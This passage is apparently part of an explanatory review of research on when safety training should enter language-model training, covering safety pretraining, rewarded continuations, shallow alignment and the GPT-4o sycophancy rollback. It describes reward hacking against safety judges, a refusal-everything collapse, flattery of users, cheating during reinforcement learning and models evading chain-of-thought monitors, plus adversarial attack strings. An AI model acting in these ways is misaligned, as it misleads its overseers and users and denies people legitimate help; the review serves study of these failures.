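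The full version also uses a warning tag, which the team inserted at random points in harmful passages. The tag allows a more cautious way of generating text, called SafeBeam. The model keeps several candidate continuations and estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It drops the half where the tag is most likely and continues with the most probable of the rest.

To see what each ingredient contributed, the team counted successful harmful requests after every model had gone through safety post-training and then benign fine-tuning on school mathematics:

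| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tag lowered the rate to 8.4%. Even before post-training, the safety-pretrained model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model pretrained in the standard way.

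The safe-only data produced the least safe model in the table, even though every document in it has the best possible safety score. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. So the average safety score of the training data is also a proxy, and it can mislead a developer even when no reward is involved.

None of this reduced ability much. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The evidence on over-refusal is less consistent. The team found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but reports a modest loss in the paper's introduction.

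### Why selecting text is gentler than rewarding rollouts

The people who wrote this web text weren't trying to get it past a safety classifier, and the text doesn't change in response to the classifier's output. The classifier will pass some harmful documents, but only those that happen to resemble safe ones.

The damage from the classifier's mistakes is therefore bounded. Suppose a filter removes a tenth of all documents. Each remaining document's share of the training data then grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If one document in 10,000 was of a harmful kind that the classifier always passes, about 1.1 in 10,000 are of that kind after filtering. The KL divergence between the filtered and the original collection is only 0.15 bits per document, however long the model trains.

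A reward for rollouts has no such ceiling. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 is of a harmful kind that the judge wrongly approves, and each round of training doubles its odds. After fourteen rounds, that kind makes up about 62% of the policy's output. The judge's error rate on any one kind of text has not changed, but the policy now writes mostly the kind that the judge gets wrong. The lie-detector experiments showed a similar contrast between learning from fixed pairs of answers and learning from the policy's own answers.

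The filter's advantage depends on mild selection. If a developer kept only the best-scoring document in a thousand, a kind of document the classifier misjudges could become up to a thousand times more common. The advantage also depends on who wrote the text. Rewritten passages come from a model, so they may contain that model's habits and errors. Maini and colleagues prompted an existing model to do the rewriting and didn't reward it for a high safety score, so it wasn't rewarded for exploiting the classifier's blind spots. A rewriter trained on a judge's score, like Meta's, is rewarded for text that exploits the judge's errors, and the new model then learns to imitate that text.

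### Errors that still get through

When a classifier fails to flag a harmful document, the new model learns to continue it like any other text. Such documents can become rarer overall while making up a growing share of the remaining harmful text, as with the harm that Jev missed.

While choosing a classifier, Maini and colleagues found that the Llama models they tried often gave high scores to harmless text. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, listing self-harm and radiation exposure as the reasons, apparently because the article jokingly calls the sun a glowing ball that sends radiation at people. The team used a combination of other models for the final scoring, but it also flagged many harmless documents. A harmless document with a score of 4 can be turned into a refusal, which teaches the new model to decline a reasonable request.

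The team's own checks would miss some errors. The team measured its classifiers against scores from GPT-4o-mini, which had also scored the web text used to train those classifiers. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges some kind of text, a classifier that repeats the mistake looks accurate. Neither filtering nor rewarding rollouts can fix a bad definition of safety, but filtering at least gives the new model no reason to exploit one.

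### Starting at different points in pretraining

Sam and colleagues used this material to test when safety data should enter pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They gave one model the rewritten passages, refusals and tagged text from the beginning. Two others got only text classed as safe for the first 20% or 60% of training, then the same mixture as the first model. A fourth got only safe text throughout. The team also trained versions without the tag.

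Each model then took the safety tests at three points: straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after benign fine-tuning on mathematics. The team also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. These were the safest starting points:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
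|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | Middle of pretraining | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20%, but accounts differ | 0% |
| Optimized attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The team gives three different accounts of the best starting point for ordinary sampling after benign fine-tuning: 20% to 60% in the abstract, 0% or 20% in the chart caption, and roughly 20% in the results text. Only 20% fits all three, so the case for waiting until 60% is weak if the model will be fine-tuned later. The difference between 0% and 20% is probably small, and another pretraining run might well reverse it, because the error bands come from sampling answers with five random seeds, not from repeating the pretraining.

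The results for the safe-only model are clearer. Under ordinary sampling, it was the least safe of the four models immediately after pretraining, which fits the finding that filtering alone can backfire.

Under SafeBeam, an early start worked best against harmful prompts that were fixed in advance, probably because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the warning tag, and an early start gives the model longer to learn what the tag marks. But models that started at 20% or 60% were much better at resisting attack strings optimized to exploit weaknesses in the particular model. The team calls this surprising and doesn't test an explanation.

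Starting early did not damage the models' abilities, which had been one of the team's concerns. The average score over seven standard tests was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text throughout. Trivia questions account for more than half of the gap between the 0% and 60% models. Under ordinary sampling, an earlier start also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. Under SafeBeam, it led to slightly more refusals, but a larger share of the answers the models gave were helpful.

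The team also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell safe from unsafe web text using only a model's final-layer activations. The probe did best on models trained on the safety data early, especially if that data included the tag. This suggests that early training makes the distinction more prominent inside the model. However, the probe's labels came from the same kind of scoring that had decided which passages to tag, so a model that had learned the scorer's mistakes would also do well on this test.

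Models that started on the safety mixture earlier also received more of it. Starting at 0% gave a model 600 billion tokens of the mixture, starting at 20% gave it 480 billion, and starting at 60% gave it 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That rules out more always being better, but a middling amount might be best whenever the model receives it. To separate the effects of timing and amount, someone would have to give every model the same amount at different times.

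Under ordinary sampling, the model with the longest exposure to safety data often wasn't the safest. Goodhart's law is unlikely to be the reason, because these models never received a reward for a safety score. The team guesses that a model trained on safety data before it understands much language learns shallow rules from that data.

### Rewarding continuations during pretraining

Meta's method comes closer to what critics have in mind. It works on one piece of text at a time:

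1. The training program splits a document into a prefix, which is the text so far, and a suffix, which is the next 128 tokens.
2. A rewriter model produces a new suffix. If the original is safe, the rewriter should copy it. If not, it should write a safe continuation of the same prefix.
3. The policy writes between 1 and 16 continuations of its own.
4. A judge scores the candidates for safety and quality.
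5. The policy learns from the result, either by imitating the best candidate or by making the best more likely and the worst less likely.

The prefix stays unsafe even when the suffix changes, so the policy is trained to steer away from unsafe material. The method doesn't need all the candidates at once, and the team tried many combinations. Early in training, the policy's own continuations are poor, and the judge usually rates the original or the rewrite higher. As the policy improves, the judge picks its continuations more often, so training uses more of the policy's own text.

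Tan and colleagues had to train the rewriter because the unmodified Llama model refused to work on unsafe text. They gave it a reward of 1 for copying a safe suffix exactly. For an unsafe suffix, the reward was the average of the judge's safety and quality scores. Even a policy that learns only from rewrites therefore imitates text from a model trained to score well with the judge. The policy cannot search for the judge's mistakes itself, but it can learn to exploit any that the rewriter found.

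The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on web text chosen to include a lot of unsafe material. Safety is the percentage of outputs that an evaluating model classified as safe, averaged over five test sets. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against an ordinary pretrained Llama model of the same size, so a score of 50 would mean the two models are equally good.

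| Training from scratch | Safety | Quality after ordinary prefixes | Quality after unsafe prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Rewrites only | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Judge picks the original or the rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Judge picks a rollout or the rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

Rewriting alone accounted for 11.5 of the 12.3 points of safety improvement. Letting the judge also choose rollouts added only 0.8 points, but it made the writing much better. A developer who cared only about this safety score could have gotten nearly all of the benefit without rewarding the policy's own text.

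The reward mattered more when the team started from a Llama model that had already finished pretraining and trained it for another 2,000 steps. In the best run, the judge chose among 16 rollouts and the original suffix, and safety rose from 76.9 to 91.1. Further ordinary pretraining on the same kind of text lowered safety slightly, to 75.5. Adding a rewrite to the judge's options gave 88.9, and training on rewrites alone gave 86.5. Quality also improved in the best run, to 73.6 after ordinary prefixes and 77.7 after unsafe ones.

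The runs from scratch had ten times as many steps, one rollout instead of 16, a different learning rule and a baseline eight points higher, so the difference between 97.5 and 91.1 doesn't show that starting earlier makes a model safer.

These runs showed no sign of overoptimization. Using more rollouts, up to 16, generally improved safety, quality and ordinary ability together. But the objection is about long training, and these runs lasted only 2,000 steps. Comparing the final models also doesn't show whether a held-out score had begun to fall during training.

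### A near-perfect score for nonsense

In the Meta team's comparison of training methods, the model with the highest safety score was useless. The policy trained on one of its own continuations for each prefix, with no judge to reject the bad ones. It soon produced strings of words and symbols that the team describes as "meaningless - but safe". It scored 99.5 for safety, but its quality was 2.0 after ordinary prefixes and 0.2 after unsafe ones, and its average on standard tests fell from 47.6 to 29.5.

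This model collapsed because it was copying its own errors. It did not learn to exploit the safety measure, since no safety score entered its training. But the result shows that if the reward had been the safety judge's verdict alone, a policy could have earned an almost perfect score by writing gibberish, much as the Qwen model did by refusing nearly everything. The judge only assesses whether a text is safe, and gibberish is safe. Meta's reward also includes a quality score, so a policy cannot do well by writing nonsense.

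Poor writing may also have raised the safety scores of the models trained from scratch, perhaps because confused text is less likely to contain anything recognizably dangerous. The model trained on the original, often unsafe text scored 85.2 for safety, against 76.9 for the ordinary Llama model, although it lost almost every quality comparison. The safety gain in continued pretraining is more convincing because the writing improved as well.

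### Who judged the results

In the safety experiments, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged text during training, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, evaluated the results. The larger model can reveal tricks that exploit the Llama model's errors in judging safety. But because both models answered the same brief question about whether a text was safe, the evaluation can't reveal flaws in the question itself.

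When the team trained for quality or factual accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B was both the training judge and the evaluator. Models trained for quality with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge won 84.3% of comparisons, against 72.1% for those trained with the Llama judge. GPT-OSS-120B may be the better training judge, or its evaluations may favour models trained on its own judgments. A later safety experiment is some evidence against this bias. GPT-OSS-120B was again the evaluator, but the model trained with it scored about the same as or lower than the model trained with the Llama judge on all five test sets. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about hate speech, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 92.3, against 96.9 for the model trained with the Llama judge.

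The policy also improved much more at safely continuing unsafe web pages than at handling direct requests, a difference that the average safety score hides. On held-out text from the same collection as the training data, safe continuations rose from 68.0% to 93.4%. On openly unsafe requests from XSTest, they rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%, so the best model still responded unsafely about half the time. The published average of 91.1 gives some test sets more weight than others, and would be 84.0 if all five counted equally.

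In later experiments, Tan and colleagues taught the policy to follow each continuation with a verdict on its safety. The policy's safety rose to 94.6, and to 98.2 when it wrote eight continuations and returned the one it judged safest. In the first attempts, nearly all the examples the policy could learn from were labeled "safe" as it became safer, and it began to call almost everything safe. On a test set that was half unsafe, it flagged fewer than 10% of the texts. Using only pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation fixed this and raised the accuracy of its verdicts to about 86%. Developers who let a model judge itself throughout training would need to keep supplying unsafe examples, because successful training makes them scarce.

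The Meta team also post-trained some of its models, but it then tested them on mathematics and reasoning, not safety. Its safety scores therefore come from pretrained models, which can continue a text but are not yet assistants. The scores don't show whether the improvement would last through instruction tuning, although lasting improvement was the team's main reason for starting early.

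## Experiments on safety training that comes late and is brief

Much of the evidence that late safety training is shallow builds on a measurement by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their pretrained base models to find which parts of an answer safety training had changed.

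Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model. At each token of an answer, they gave the pretrained and chat versions of a model the request and the answer so far, then calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, which suggests that safety training had not changed how the models handle dangerous content in general. Past the opening, the chat models continued a harmful answer much as the pretrained models did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

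A few opening words were also enough to make the pretrained models appear safe. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining on human text already teaches a model how to continue a refusal, so safety training only has to make the model produce the first words.

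Further training can also easily remove those words. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the first few tokens of its answers changed the most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Harmless data did less damage, and the amount varied with the model and the dataset. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests after training on dialogue summaries, but to only 3.3% after training on school mathematics. Gemma started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% after training on any of the harmless datasets tested.

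### Why the change collects in the first few words

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern to how models learn from example refusals. In next-token training, the push on the correct token's score is one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a 2% chance, the push is 0.98. Later words are more predictable, and if the model gives one of them a 90% chance, the push is 0.1. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the refusal.

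Their theorem covers both training on example refusals and direct preference optimization. It shows that as the model approaches certainty about the later tokens, their contribution to the update shrinks towards zero. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around one half, far from certainty, so the theorem describes an idealized case. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the training signal concentrates on early tokens and decays later in the answer.

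Reinforcement learning produces the same result in a different way. The judge scores only what the policy writes, and a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely writes the middle of a harmful answer. Most groups of rollouts then contain no harmful opening, so training has nothing to correct in them. Qi and colleagues describe the refusal opening as a "shortcut or reward hacking scheme" that training barely penalizes.

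A KL penalty would also do little to discourage the shortcut. Suppose a pretrained model opens harmfully 70% of the time and with a refusal 30% of the time. Changing those probabilities to 1% and 99%, while leaving everything after the opening alone, produces a KL divergence from the original model of only about 1.6 bits.

Neither explanation strictly depends on safety training coming late. Lyu and colleagues' account applies only to a model that can already finish a refusal once it has started one. A model early in pretraining can't, so refusals in its training text might teach it something about the whole answer. This is a reason to expect early safety data to affect more than the opening of an answer, though their experiments don't test this. The reinforcement learning shortcut is available at any stage once the policy can write a fluent refusal.

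### Newer models and deeper late training

Newer models share the weakness found in the 2024 study. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested several model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and found that refusal rates fell sharply once a harmful answer was under way. Claude Sonnet 4 continued to refuse further into a harmful answer than most.

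Their other finding complicates the idea that late training leaves the inside of a model unchanged. They inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, then trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations at that marker. The classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, so the activations contained the information needed to stop, even though the models kept writing. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evidence is compatible with the shallow alignment hypothesis in selected models, but does not prove that post-training affects only style or leaves the circuits for reasoning unchanged.

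Greater capability alone may not solve the problem. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) applied the same preference training to three models that read both images and text. The more capable the model was, the more the largest changes in its token predictions affected format instead of content. The training made the newest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, slightly less safe on the paper's test of hidden consequences. However, all three models learned from the same fixed dataset, and the strongest may have had little left to learn from it.

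Late training can also change how a model behaves further into its answers. Qi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 safety examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The model then differed from the pretrained model much further into harmful answers. The success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test set and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another, while the model's win rate on a general chat test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also lost less safety when the team later trained it on harmless data, though training on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

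*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The difference between the model's aligned and unaligned versions is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This measurement locates the change but does not establish that it survives attack. Still, together with the recovery examples, it is hard to reconcile with the view that late training can change only the first few tokens of a response. How far the change extends depends largely on which situations the training covers.

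### Safety-pretrained and post-trained models after a mathematics course

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, offer the most direct comparison of early and late safety training. They define "native safety" as safety that a model acquires in pretraining and that survives further training. They compared SafeLM-1.7B, a safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues had built from rewritten web text and refusals, with SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary pretrained model of the same size.

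They also tried to transfer the other model's safety to the ordinary model by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. The ordinary model, as the student, wrote its own answers to prompts from the safety-pretraining data. At each token, training moved its prediction towards what the teacher would have predicted at that point. The student also trained on ordinary instructions at the same time, to preserve its usefulness.

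Every model in the comparison went through safety post-training, and then through one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics. A classifier counted harmful answers on four sets of harmful requests before and after the mathematics. Ability is the average accuracy on four standard tests:

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
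| Safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Distilled from the safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Distilled from a safety-post-trained model | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Distilled on the safety-pretrained teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |

All five models looked safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the model with only late safety training gave harmful answers about 18 times as often as the safety-pretrained one. This is good evidence that safety from pretraining lasts longer, but the safety-pretrained model had also seen far more safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

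The safety-pretrained model seems much less useful. It scored 26.6% on a test with four options per question and 21.1% on one with five, barely better than guessing. In school mathematics it scored 5.3%, against 31.8% for the post-trained model. Maini and colleagues found almost no loss of ability when they compared unfiltered text with their safety mixture, so differences in how the two base models were pretrained, besides the safety data, could account for much of the gap.

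A model this weak might also give few harmful answers because it gives few competent answers of any kind. The distilled student makes that explanation less convincing, because it was as capable as the post-trained model and still lost much less of its safety.

The student got its safety training from the teacher only after it had finished ordinary pretraining. Its results therefore also count against the idea that safety has to be present from the beginning in order to last. Extra distillation alone can't explain the result, because a safety-post-trained teacher gave no such protection under the same procedure. Training on the safety-pretrained teacher's own answers didn't give this protection either, because the student had to be corrected on its own mistakes.

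That result seems to conflict with the lie-detector experiments, where learning from the policy's own outputs produced more deception. The different training targets probably explain this. Training a policy to maximize a detector's score rewards it for finding the detector's errors, whereas training a student to match a teacher's predictions can pass on the teacher's faults but doesn't reward the student for finding new ones.

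The advantage was smaller when the student was less similar to the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student went from 0.44% harmful answers to 11.86% after training on mathematics, compared with a rise from 0.47% to 16.66% for ordinary safety post-training. The advantage disappeared when harmful examples made up a fifth or more of the later training data, while the safety-pretrained model stayed much safer. The results also varied greatly with the choice of test. On unsafe questions from another collection, the smaller distilled student gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time after training on mathematics alone, and the post-trained model did so 38.4% of the time. Since only one safety-pretrained teacher was available, all these results depend on its particular strengths.

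### Whether safety data has to come first or last

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the order of the training data while keeping the amount fixed. They started with a model of about a billion parameters that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained it on two more blocks of 500 million tokens each. One block was web text, and the other contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The safety block came last in half of the runs and first in the other half. Every run then had the same instruction tuning, which taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training for helpfulness.

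Preference training made all of the models refuse less. The table gives the fall in the refusal rate on harmful requests, in percentage points:

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Half a billion tokens of web text were enough to remove most of the protection. In this experiment, then, safety data did more good late in pretraining than earlier. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use safety data only at the start, but less of one for a programme that keeps using it. Sam and colleagues found that the best starting point depended on how the model generated its text, but all their schedules that used the safety mixture kept it until the end of pretraining.

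The safety text made a difference to refusal only after later training, even when that training had nothing to do with safety. In the main experiment, which used a single final block, models with safety text and models with web text had refusal scores within about a point of each other after instruction tuning, so a developer testing them at that stage would have had no reason to prefer one. After reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web-text model's refusal score had fallen by 16.9 points and the safety-text model's by 6.1, though both had learned the task equally well.

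It is less clear that the protected model was safer. That model also refused more harmless requests that looked risky, and an independent classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' outputs were. Lu and colleagues conclude that what survived was a broad habit of refusing. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would have made this habit look like better judgement.

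The effect also faded as the safety block became a smaller share of total training. The same 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusal in a model trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion, and about 0.5 at four trillion. A brief intervention at the end of a very long pretraining run may therefore do almost nothing. If the effect depends on that share, a developer with a four-trillion-token model would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to make up 1% of its training.

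A related experiment supports spreading the data across pretraining and post-training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a fixed amount of text about music, varying how much of it they put in each stage. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models given more of the music text in pretraining predicted music less well right after post-training, but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. The paper places the best split somewhere between putting all the text in pretraining and putting it all in post-training. But it also reports that retention improved consistently as more of the text moved into pretraining, so it is unclear where the best split lies.

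The proposed explanation comes from a simple linear network. Features that are absent when post-training starts stay absent, so post-training has to alter features that other tasks also use. Later fine-tuning on those tasks overwrites the changes. Early exposure creates separate features for the music text, which fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change. Language models are much more complicated than this network, but if the explanation holds for them, bad habits, such as a trick that satisfies a safety judge, should also be harder to remove if the model learned them early.

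### When the problem comes from another reward

Late safety training may also have to deal with faults that other parts of post-training introduce. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models that learn to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning. Misalignment on separate evaluations rose clearly as the models began to cheat, with no such increase in runs where the models never learned to cheat.

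One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to change the training prompts to present the cheating as aligned behaviour. Models trained this way still cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to teach the same idea through synthetic documents, without the special prompts. The model adopted the belief convincingly, expressing it under direct questioning, defending it in debate and holding to it under adversarial prompting. But the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment, so an evaluator who asked the model only what it believed would have wrongly thought the training had worked.

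*ClawSafety* (2026) summarises a study by Plaut (2026), which found that safety training in language-model agents persisted through later training for helpfulness. But the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agentic tasks and chat, so a developer who measured it in one setting could misjudge it in the other.

### What fragility says about the measure

These experiments mostly test how durable a model's safety is, and seldom test whether the model has learned to exploit its safety measure. The rise from 2.58% to 14.16% in the comparison by Shang and colleagues shows that post-training left safety easy to remove, but we can't infer from it how many of a judge's mistakes the model would have found if the same training had lasted ten times as long.

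Critics can therefore accept every result about fragility and still object to safety rewards at every stage. Their best argument is that a short run changes the policy less, so it may end before overoptimization begins. A judge that played no part in pretraining can also evaluate the pretrained model independently. This second advantage is limited, because even a brief run against the judge ends its independence, and the developer then needs another judge to check the final model. But a developer who uses the same judge at every stage never gets an independent evaluation from it.

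The best argument from defenders of safety rewards at every stage is that a model trained briefly learns the easiest way to pass the safety measure. Learning to open with a refusal is one example. Another is the Qwen team's model, which learned to refuse nearly everything in a single post-training run.

But such flaws are relatively easy to notice, since anyone who counts refusals can see that a model refuses too much. Dangerous advice in wording that the judge accepts is harder to notice, and long training gives a policy more opportunity to learn to produce it. The reply shows that postponing safety training isn't a safe default, but it doesn't show that rewarding safety from the start is harmless.

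The experiments also suggest improvements that neither side's position requires. Recovery examples and distillation both made the effects of late safety training last longer by training the model on situations that don't arise in ordinary refusals. Placing safety text at the end of pretraining also helped. None of these methods requires optimizing a policy for a safety score throughout training.

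### A fair comparison of early and late rewards

A literature search found no experiment that spreads the same safety reward over different stages of training while keeping the total amount of optimization the same. The music experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closest, but it used no safety score or reward and measured only how well the models predicted text.

An experiment could pretrain three copies of a small model on the same text in the same order. Two copies would each get 4,000 safety updates, with the same judge, prompts and number of rollouts. One would get them in 40 blocks of 100 spread over the last four fifths of pretraining, and the other would get them all at the end. The third copy would get none. The first fifth of pretraining would have to stay free of rewards, and the reward would need a term for quality, because a safety judge tends to pass the nonsense that a model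 writes early in pretraining.

Matching the KL divergence is harder because pretraining adds to it too, so the researchers could measure each rewarded model's distance from the unrewarded copy. Schedules with the same number of updates would probably produce different distances, because ordinary pretraining between the blocks would undo some of the changes. They would have to run each schedule at several strengths and compare models that ended up equally far from the copy. They should also record the divergence each block adds, because a model can move far from the copy and then return.

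A held-out judge with labels from a different source would score all the models throughout, on harmful and harmless requests, and people would check a sample of its verdicts. The most informative figure would be the share of answers that the training judge passes but people call harmful. The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same harmless data and measure everything again. Each schedule would need several complete runs, because two runs with identical settings can differ a lot.

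Suppose the model with spread-out rewards gave harmful answers to 6% of requests before the fine-tuning and 7% after, while the model with late rewards went from 4% to 14%. A company that keeps its model's weights private and never trains it further might prefer the late rewards. A company that releases its weights for others to fine-tune would have good reason to choose the spread-out rewards, unless most of the remaining 7% were harmful answers that its own judge could not detect.

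## What developers have reported from their own training runs

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that it had finished releasing three days earlier. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update, what it tested and why it released the model anyway.

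### How a new reward tipped the balance

The fault arose in post-training, where OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several rewards, each with its own weight. These rewards measured, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data.

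OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish how it weighted the rewards, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

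| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training favours flattery over candid answers once the ratings' weight exceeds about 43%. If the weight starts at 20% and each of three changes effectively adds ten points, candid answers will still score comfortably higher when any one change is tested alone. All three together raise the weight to 50%, which is enough for training to favour flattery.

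This happened late in training, and probably quickly. OpenAI didn't say how long the reinforcement learning ran. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, so the run was presumably short compared with pretraining. If so, the case suggests that keeping a run short doesn't protect a developer from a flawed reward. Pretraining on human text had already taught the model how to flatter, so reinforcement learning only had to make flattery more frequent.

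The case is weaker evidence about safety rewards specifically, because the new reward measured approval, not safety. It does show that another reward can outweigh a safeguard that is still in place. A developer who rewarded safety at every stage would run the same risk whenever a new reward diluted the safety reward.

The ratings also may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report a run that removed only the ratings reward.

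### Why the tests approved the update

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the reward and the test, so the test was not an independent check on whether approval was misleading.

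OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

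Two days of monitoring after the release revealed a problem. This fits Subramani's expectation that people can usually detect the damage from an imperfect proxy by other means, though here they detected it only after the model had reached the public.

### What OpenAI keeps its graders from seeing

By September 2026, OpenAI was proposing much stricter rules for reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not have access to the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer. This is meant to avoid training models to evade monitors that read this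 reasoning. Mowshowitz proposes nearly the same limit.

The guidelines still allow a developer to reward safe actions. They recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that try to exploit a testing environment. They also recommend having both AI agents and people check the training data so that such exploits don't earn a reward. The data checks are more promising, because they remove the conflict between rewards that gives models an incentive to evade.

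Developers can accidentally expose a model's reasoning to graders, as OpenAI did during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the models harder to monitor.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety reward need not be the cause, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, some changes in architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data to signs that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Critics who blame safety training for a fall in monitorability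 therefore have to rule out ordinary progress in capability.

### Alignment changes from pretraining to reinforcement learning

GPT-6 Astra also comes closest of the models in these records to a commercial system with safety measures at every stage. OpenAI says that its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Changes to the data and the grading need not involve the same judge, and the data changes need not involve a safety score at all. The critics' argument about prolonged optimization applies to this programme only to the extent that the stages used a common measure.

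The reported results were mostly good. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks taken from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra also stayed within its authorization better, resisted jailbreaks better, and handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. By contrast, the Qwen team saw a collapse into refusal when it rewarded a classifier's verdict alone.

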